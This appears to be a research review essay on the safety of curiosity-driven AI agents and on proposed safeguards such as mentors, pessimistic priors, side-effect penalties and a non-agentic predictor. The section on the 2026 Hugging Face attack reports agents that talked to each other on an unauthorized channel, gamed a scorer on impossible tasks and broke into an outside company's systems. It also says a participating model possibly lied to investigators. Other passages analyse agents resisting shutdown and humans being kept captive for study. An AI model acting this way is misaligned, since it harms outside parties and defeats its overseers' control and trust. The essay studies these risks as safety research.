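The proposed objective subtracts penalties for observation, action, computation and memory from the agent's reward for learning. These penalties would limit the agent's expansion, but they depend only on the resources it uses, so an action that used few resources would incur a small penalty even if it ruined a nearby town. *Artificial Agency Program* proposes experiments to test its hypotheses but doesn't report any results, so the claim about capability expansion remains a conjecture. It also acknowledges that prediction and control often don't go together. For instance, an agent may have a lot of control over something that teaches it nothing.

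### Whether curiosity itself amounts to power-seeking

In the arguments so far, an agent seeks power only as a means to information. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent can seek power as a direct result of curiosity, even when power brings no immediate reward. Hayashi and Takahashi extend the concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

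Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It still maximizes reward. Hayashi and Takahashi show that a term in its objective also appears in an estimate of empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Leaving out the sums over steps, their equation is

estimated empowerment = I(actions; future history) − KL(best policy ‖ agent's policy)

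As the agent learns, its policy approaches the best one and the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent ends up maximizing empowerment.

This step seems to need more support. When the KL divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the first term on the right, but the equation doesn't require that term to be large. An agent in a locked cell could estimate its empowerment perfectly and find it close to zero. To show that the agent seeks power, one would also have to show that it prefers situations in which the first term is larger.

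Hayashi and Takahashi also treat the pursuit of empowerment as a kind of curiosity. In their example, an agent choosing between two regions with the same immediate reward prefers the one that offers more possible actions and more information. But the example doesn't show which advantage matters. An information-seeker would choose the fixed telescope over the familiar panel of switches.

The paper has no experiments, and it assumes unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment. It gives a reason to worry when designers add a reward for empowerment to help an agent explore. For an agent that seeks only information, power still seems to be a means to information, which is enough to support the premise about resources.

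### The argument that humanity is interesting

When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest approach was to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

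Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity as compression progress gives this idea some support. People are neither pure noise nor perfectly predictable, so a learner could keep improving its model of them for a long time, and probably for longer than its model of a bare rock. But the agent is rewarded only for improving its model, so once the model stops improving, observing people gives it no more reward than observing the rock.

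In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Even if it found flourishing interesting at first, it would eventually satisfy its curiosity. He says scientists have built colonies for extremely happy rats, then gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Shin raises a similar worry, comparing Musk's idea to a 1967 story in which a computer destroys humanity and keeps five survivors to torture.

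The formula for information gain supports Alexander here. An experiment is most informative when the agent's hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions about its result. An agent that has watched people for years has few open questions about their ordinary lives, so it may learn little from seeing a commuter catch the same train again, and much more from a situation it has rarely seen. The agent has no reason to prefer delightful rare situations to sieges and famines, which are also rare in many places.

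Alexander also suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then study simulated people instead. This is possible for an agent with limited computing power. The ideal agent of Sun and colleagues, which nobody can build, has already drawn every conclusion from its data, so it would need to observe actual people to learn more. This supports Musk's view, but only for that ideal agent.

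"Interesting" may also mean something different to the agent than to Musk. Alexander imagines that our fingerprints turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, and our food culture a boring consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow human fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. The example is deliberately absurd, but an information-seeking agent does value a nat about fingerprints as much as a nat about music.

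### What eight billion people could teach the agent

The bound on diminishing gains allows a rough test of both sides. Suppose the agent asks each person a question with 1,000 possible answers. If it treats people as interchangeable, like repeated rolls of one die, its expected gain from the next answer is below 999/(2*n*) nats after *n* answers. By the eight-billionth person, the expected gain is at most about 0.00000006 nats. The agent would expect to learn about three million times as much from the first toss of a new coin of unknown bias.

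But people aren't interchangeable. At the other extreme, the agent might treat each person as a new die with its own unknown biases, about which the earlier people reveal nothing. It might also treat each person's answer as a lasting fact about that person, like the coin in a sealed box:

| How the agent's hypotheses treat people | Gain from the first person | Gain from the eight-billionth | Total |
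|---|---|---|---|
| As interchangeable | 0.42 nats | At most 0.00000006 nats | Less than 8,000 nats |
| As unrelated dice | 0.42 nats | 0.42 nats | 3.4 billion nats |
| As sealed boxes with 1,000 equally likely contents | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats | 55 billion nats |

Realistic hypotheses would lie in between, since people are alike in many ways and differ in others. The range is so wide that no one can tell from the mathematics alone whether the agent would soon lose interest in people. That depends on how much detail about individuals its hypotheses can express.

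Even the largest total gives the agent a reason only to ask everyone the question once, not to let people live well. Alexander similarly predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then get rid of the originals. The agent would have a reason to keep people around if they continued to produce things it couldn't predict, such as new inventions, languages and jokes, and if its hypotheses treated these as facts worth learning rather than as chance.

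Musk's argument is most convincing early in an agent's life, because people are probably among the richest sources of information for an agent that has only begun to study them. An agent with a short fixed lifespan might never come close to learning everything people could teach it, although it could still run a destructive experiment at its last step. An agent that runs for thousands of years has much more time to find something more informative than people.

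### The cost of sparing people

Musk compares a world with people to a world without them, but an information-seeking agent compares every plan available to it. It might prefer humanity to an empty planet and still prefer keeping a few thousand people in a laboratory to having eight billion living freely, because that would leave more land and electricity for other research. To prove that people would be safe, Musk would need to show that leaving humanity intact is better for the agent than all such alternatives.

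The agent might lose little by leaving people alone, though. Suppose it could use all the Sun's light, and that what it learned was proportional to the energy it used. Earth receives a little less than one two-billionth of that light, so the agent would give up about that share of its total learning by leaving Earth its sunlight. If a free humanity was worth more to it than this, and it had no way to get the same information with less energy, it would leave the sunlight alone.

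This calculation could go either way, because both quantities are tiny fractions of what such an agent could learn. The agent has no affection for people, so it wouldn't give up even a little information to spare them. But it would also have no reason to destroy them if their existence didn't reduce what it could learn. The result also depends on the agent's limits. An agent that can't leave Earth has to find its energy here, where people already use much of what is available. Even an agent that could leave might start with the nearest resources if it valued later discoveries less than earlier ones.

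Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with. People who are free to act may surprise an information-seeking agent in ways that captives can't. This gives the agent some reason to leave people free, but not to prevent their suffering.

A defender of the fourth premise might reply that a free and healthy humanity is only one of countless ways to arrange the same matter, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the most informative. This is another counting argument, and Thorstad's objection applies again, since the number of alternatives doesn't determine which is best. But he relied on upbringing or training to connect an agent's goals with human interests, and an objective that contains only information gain has no such connection. The fourth premise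 therefore seems more likely than not for a very capable agent with a long life, but nobody has come close to calculating the comparison involved.

### Learning for a task: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of the research nonprofit METR and a contractor found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been learning how the program that scored their test worked.

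Some of the problems in the test were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get the automated scoring system to accept the results. They divided up the research into how to exploit the system, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of it.

This is a real case of agents doing harm while looking for information. Nobody had asked them to attack a company outside the test. It gives limited support to the premises about harmful experiments and about access, because the agents broke into someone else's systems to get information. The harm was a computer intrusion, so it isn't evidence that agents would physically injure people to learn something.

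The agents wanted to understand the scorer because this would help them get a better score, so their interest in it isn't evidence of pure curiosity either. If OpenAI had given them full marks at the start, they would have had much less reason to study it. An information-seeking agent would want to know how the scorer worked whatever its marks, if that was the most informative thing it could learn.

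The agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves also suggests that they were not motivated purely by curiosity. In Mother Jones's account, one agent wrote that it should obey the collective. It tried to delay, but the others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail individually. An agent that values only changes in its own beliefs would give no weight to what the rest of the group learned, so it would agree only if it expected to learn more from the experiment than from everything it could do afterwards.

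The conclusion about motive is less certain than the fact of the attack. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have.

The difference in motive also affects what could prevent such an attack. If these agents wanted to understand the scorer only to improve their results, OpenAI could have removed that motive by showing them how it worked, though they might then have used the knowledge to cheat. An information-seeking agent would still have wanted to learn other things after reading the explanation, and these might have included what else Hugging Face kept on its computers.

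## Ways to make such an agent safe

Proposals for making a curious agent safe change who chooses the exploratory actions, how the agent treats outcomes it has never seen, what it wants to know, or whether it acts at all. Each of them turns a pure information-seeker into something else:

| What changes | Proposal | Does the agent still seek only information? |
|---|---|---|
| Who explores | A mentor takes the exploratory actions | No, it seeks reward the rest of the time |
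| How it treats the unknown | It assumes the worst, or asks for help | No, it seeks reward |
| What it wants | A narrower question, a stopping point or a penalty for side effects | Partly |
| Whether it acts | It answers questions but chooses no experiments | No, it has no goal of its own |

The theorems behind the first two rows are about reward-seeking agents, so applying them to an information-seeking agent requires a further argument, which doesn't always succeed.

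### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their theorems about the destruction of agents that explore too much. At each step, Mentee either chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets a mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or a program that the designers already trust.

Mentee is uncertain about two things, the environment and the mentor's policy. It calculates how much it would learn about both from letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more:

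probability of deferring = Σ_m Σ_k [ 1 / (*m*²(*m* + 1)) ] · min{ 1, (η/*m*) V(*m*, *k*) }

V(*m*, *k*) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps of the mentor's actions, with *k* running from 0 to *m* − 1. The designer sets the constant η. Including recent values of V makes the mentor more likely to stay in charge long enough for Mentee to learn what it expected to learn. If Mentee steadily expects *g* nats per step from the mentor, the formula reduces to η*g*, with a maximum of 1. For example, if η is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, Mentee defers on 5% of steps.

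Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee. Theorem 3 states that the probability of deferring tends to zero with probability 1, because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn about the world and the mentor. Theorem 4 states that, also with probability 1, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor:

lim inf (value of Mentee's policy − value of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0

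Both theorems assume that Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor. They also assume that its priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but Theorem 4 is a weak guarantee if the mentor is poor.

The experiment took place on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of its steps, and its average reward was higher than that of BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell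 into traps.

These three had no mentor, so the comparison mostly shows how much it helps to have one that knows where the traps are. Beating a mentor that moves at random is also a modest achievement. But the experiment shows that a small amount of guidance can be enough, and that an agent can learn from a safe mentor without copying its random moves.

Cohen and colleagues warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and fall into a trap while trying to collect reward. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. They suggest a pilot as the mentor for an agent that flies a plane and a surgeon for one that performs surgery. The mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger. A pilot may never perform a sequence of movements that would crash the plane, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if she couldn't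 tell that it was dangerous.

Mentee can leave exploration to its mentor because it also has reward to collect. A pure information-seeker does nothing but explore, so the same rule would leave it only watching the mentor. It would learn only what the mentor's actions revealed, and if the mentor never opened a certain door, it would never see the room behind it. The designer could let it run its own experiments whenever it wasn't deferring, but the mentor was supposed to take over those experiments.

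### Assuming the worst

Mentee's remaining danger comes from trusting its beliefs in situations it hasn't met before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with a reward-seeking agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses.

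Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that a bridge will hold and 6% to the hypothesis that it will collapse. If β is 0.85, the agent keeps only the first hypothesis and crosses. If β is 0.95, it has to keep both, so it plans as if the bridge will collapse.

Such an agent would hardly explore on its own, so it also has a mentor. It defers to the mentor when, according to a guess drawn from its beliefs, the mentor could do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case, or when that worst case is zero. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

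The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program could recognize E within certain limits of time and memory. It gives a lower bound:

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*)

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true environment. To define *c*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second world that matches the true one until E happens and then never gives reward again. The ratio of this world's prior probability to *w* is *c*. Until E happens, the two worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the second world among its hypotheses, causing E is worth nothing in the worst case, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

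The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a hundred and *c* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that the agent's confidence in the true environment could first be raised if the mentor chose the actions for a long period. If that brought *w* to 0.9, a β of 0.999991 would be enough.

This guarantee applies even to harm that the designers can't define. It would cover the poisoned lake, which trap avoidance did not, as long as the mentor never poisons a lake. The agent can still learn to choose differently from its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, but the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often, whatever the value of β.

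The main limitations are that the theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and that the calculation is intractable unless the set of hypotheses is very simple.

### The Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) describes a simpler version of this idea. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

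If the agent gives probability *p* to receiving −L forever, the value it expects is at most

1 − (L + 1)*p*

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With an L of 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor tends to zero, and give a rate of convergence, which the 2020 result lacked.

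Their safety result is also stronger. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event, and C a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never causes the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. This holds with certainty, and it doesn't get weaker in a more complex environment. But each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L required, so the agent has to be far more cautious to avoid disasters that are hard to describe.

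More caution means more work for the mentors. The expected number of steps on which a low expected value triggers a handover is at most

[ L/(1 − γ) ] ln(1/*w*)

where *w* is again the prior probability of the true environment. With an L of 999, a γ of 0.99 and a *w* of 0.01, this comes to about 460,000 steps over the agent's whole life. The number is finite, but an agent with a short fixed lifespan could reach its last step before the bound meant anything.

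The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened often enough. If a mentor keeps causing some minor harm, that harm becomes a precedent, and the agent may cause it too.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable and can't tell good surprises from bad ones. If no mentor could achieve some valuable result, the agent may never achieve it either. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

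### Pessimism and curiosity together

An information-seeker looks for the novelty that these agents avoid, but a designer could try to combine the two by having the agent maximize its worst-case information gain. The second world in Cohen and Hutter's proof would then be one in which the agent's sensors go blank forever after E. Even if the agent thought it very unlikely that poisoning the lake would blank its sensors, it couldn't rule this out, so it would leave the lake alone.

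The attempt runs into two problems. The agent would have the same reason not to open its first sealed box, so it could learn little until the mentor had opened some. The usual definition of information gain also counts disasters as informative. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that poisoning the lake blanks its sensors, it gains 6.9 nats by finding out that the hypothesis is true. The agent would learn a lot in the supposed worst case, so pessimism wouldn't deter it. The designer would have to exclude this gain from the objective, as with the fatal lever. All of this is an inference from the definitions, since the theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen cover only reward.

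### Asking for help before irreversible errors

A pessimistic agent treats anything unprecedented as dangerous. An agent could instead judge how much a new situation resembles familiar ones and ask for help only when the resemblance is weak.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The paper shows that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes were harmless, both the rate of asking and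 the shortfall in safety compared with the mentor can approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also collect reward. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent cannot observe beforehand which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help or prior knowledge.

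Their agent first decides what it would do in its current state. It then looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance between the two states is more than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor; otherwise it acts by itself. This works only if similar states require similar actions, an assumption Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the designer would need a way of describing the spots that placed them far apart.

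Over a known lifespan of T steps, the number of requests and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore tends to zero as T grows, but this may happen very slowly. The table shows the value of this expression for a lifespan of a million steps, ignoring constants:

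| Dimensions | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the growth is barely slower than T when *n* is large. They suggest giving the agent data from the mentor at the start, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

The agent's lifespan also affects how readily it asks, because the threshold is ε = T^(−1/(*n* + 1)). With one dimension, an agent that will live for 100 steps asks when the nearest example is more than 0.1 away. For a lifespan of a million steps, the threshold falls to 0.001, because the agent has many more chances to make a fatal error. If the lifespan isn't known in advance, the agent can use a standard method in which it plans for a short life and doubles the planned length each time it survives that long.

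The agent must measure similarity perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call detecting such situations a major open problem. They also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and knows which class of policies includes the mentor's. They add that a mentor may not always be available.

This agent isn't an information-seeker either, since it aims to do as well as the mentor. The bound on its requests for help grows with the *n*th power of the distance between the two farthest-apart states it visits. An agent that keeps seeking unfamiliar states would increase that distance, so its need for help might never diminish.

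### Limiting the question

A designer who wants to keep the agent curious could limit what it is curious about. Let θ stand for the unknown environment, as before, and φ for the answer to one chosen question about it. The agent then maximizes

I(φ; future observations)

instead of I(θ; future observations). Lu and colleagues proposed learning targets of this kind to stop agents from wasting time on irrelevant facts, but a target could also make an agent safer.

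In the lake example, the unrestricted agent poisoned the lake because it expected to learn slightly more that way. If it sought only to learn how the oxygen in the living lake varies with temperature, the lake's collapse would teach it little about that, so it would keep measuring.

Giving an agent a narrow question doesn't make it safe if the best way to answer the question is harmful. An agent that wanted to know only whether rumors cause banks to fail would still spread false rumors in town after town. Restricting the question limits how much the agent wants to know, but not how much damage it will do for each nat of information. The restriction can even make the agent less cautious, because an agent with one question loses nothing by destroying the lake if that answers it, while an agent with many questions loses whatever else it could have learned there.

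### Curiosity that ends

The designer could also tell the agent when to stop. In the example of the banks, an agent that stops once it is 90% sure either way spreads rumors in eight or nine towns on average. An agent that has to be 99% sure spreads them in nearly twenty. The lower threshold spares about ten towns, but the first few suffer in both cases.

Satisfying the agent's curiosity would make it easier to shut down. Once the agent has its answer, it gains nothing more from running, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. Until it has the answer, its incentive to resist is undiminished.

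The safety of a stopping rule depends largely on how the designer writes it. As with a fixed lifespan, the agent has a reason to disable a rule that isn't part of its objective. If its objective is to maximize the probability of eventually becoming 99% sure, it gains nothing by continuing after that point. Without a discount factor, though, it would accept any amount of delay and damage to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent with a poor set of hypotheses may also become 99% sure of a wrong answer and stop.

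### Penalties for side effects

Another way to limit the agent is to charge it for the changes it makes:

objective = expected information gain − λ · (size of the side effects)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty in nats. In the lake example, poisoning was better than measuring by half a nat, so any penalty above that would prevent it. But if the agent expected to learn five nats more from the poisoning, a penalty of one nat would not stop it. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows harm whenever the agent expects to learn enough from it.

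The designer also has to decide what to compare the lake with. If the penalty measures how much the lake has changed from its original state, a natural drought counts against the agent, which gives it a reason to dam the river downstream. If the penalty compares the lake with how it would have been had the agent done nothing, the drought no longer counts. But the agent then has to predict how the lake would have been, and it plans to avoid only the side effects that its hypotheses can express.

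A broad measure of side effects penalizes nearly every experiment, since even opening a box changes something, while a narrow measure misses any effect the designer forgot to include. For example, if the list of protected things includes fish but not the people who drink the water, the agent receives no penalty for making those people ill.

### Who draws the boundary

To restrict an agent's question, designers have to decide in advance what it may ask. To set a stopping point, they have to decide how sure it needs to be, and to set a penalty, they have to decide which effects matter. Cohen and Hutter start from the difficulty of making such decisions, since designers can't define all bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment. If they could, they could program an agent to avoid them.

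Their alternative is to set the boundary by precedent. The agent may do what has happened before, and a mentor decides what happens for the first time. The designer doesn't have to write a list, but someone still has to choose the mentor. A mentor who sees nothing wrong with poisoning a lake can set a precedent for it. The people who drink from the lake are affected by the boundary, but they have a say in it only if the operators give them one.

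An agent with an explicit limit can do anything its designer forgot to forbid. Binding the agent to precedent instead stops it from doing useful things that nobody has done before, which is a serious drawback if its purpose is discovery. When mistakes are permanent, though, missing some useful actions is probably better than allowing harmful ones that the designer overlooked.

### Scientist AI

The most radical proposal is to keep the information-seeking agent's beliefs but take away its choice of actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would model the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. It could assist human researchers or check the plans of other AI systems.

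*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal safety argument and divides the system into three stages. The first stage turns raw text into statements that separate facts from claims. If a newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, the system records that the newspaper said so but leaves open whether it is true. This is meant to stop the system from imitating the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote its data.

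In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement given the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior that the ideal information-seeking agent would hold. A separate component, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

The third stage is ordinary code that decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is above a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

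The safety argument depends mainly on how the Predictor learns. It trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training rewards or penalizes it for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can forecast that an answer will cause a panic, but training has never rewarded it for causing or preventing one. Observations made after its release can only be added to the data for a later round of training.

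A Predictor could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one in a billion Predictors in every group were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

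These numbers are illustrative, and the strength of the result depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few Predictors would do by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favors such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove either. The first stage also has no finished algorithm, only a list of requirements.

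The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. It also measures safety by what an ideal reasoner could foresee from the data, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

### Science without experiments

Scientist AI doesn't choose what to observe, so it isn't an information-seeker. This removes its incentive to poison lakes, but also its means of settling questions that existing records can't answer. For example, the Predictor might correctly give an uncertain answer about whether rumors cause banks to fail, no matter how long it trained on the records.

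People could run the experiments instead. The system could estimate how much they would learn from each possible experiment, and they could choose among its suggestions. But if they always ran the most informative one, they and the system together would behave like an information-seeking agent. The safeguards would then be their judgment and the check on harm.

That check may be least reliable for the most informative experiments, because their results are the ones the Predictor can't predict. It might still rule out harm from every possible result, as with the coin in a sealed box, but it could hardly do so for the release of a new compound into a lake. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to build an agent around the Predictor, with any goals written in code that people can inspect, but their argument doesn't cover the safety of such agents, so the safety of a system that runs experiments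 remains an open question.

### Answers that change the world

Even a system that only answers questions can influence what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if people hear a forecast below 20%, but a forecast above 20% would start a run and raise the chance to 90%. Both "5%" and "90%" would be accurate forecasts, because the bank's chance of failing would match whichever one people heard.

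An information-seeking agent might prefer to announce 90%, because bank runs are rare and it would learn more from one. The Predictor has no such preference. Bengio and colleagues have it treat the release of a forecast as an outside action and estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. The surrounding code then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using rules that people have written and can inspect. A sensible rule would choose 5% here.

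Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose the bank has a 90% chance of failing without a government rescue and a 5% chance with one, and the government would rescue it after any forecast above 50%. A forecast of 90% would be far too high because it would trigger the rescue, and a forecast of 5% would be far too low because it would not. In such cases the code can choose the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points and leaves the bank without a rescue. A forecast of 51% would be wrong by 46 points but would lead to a rescue.
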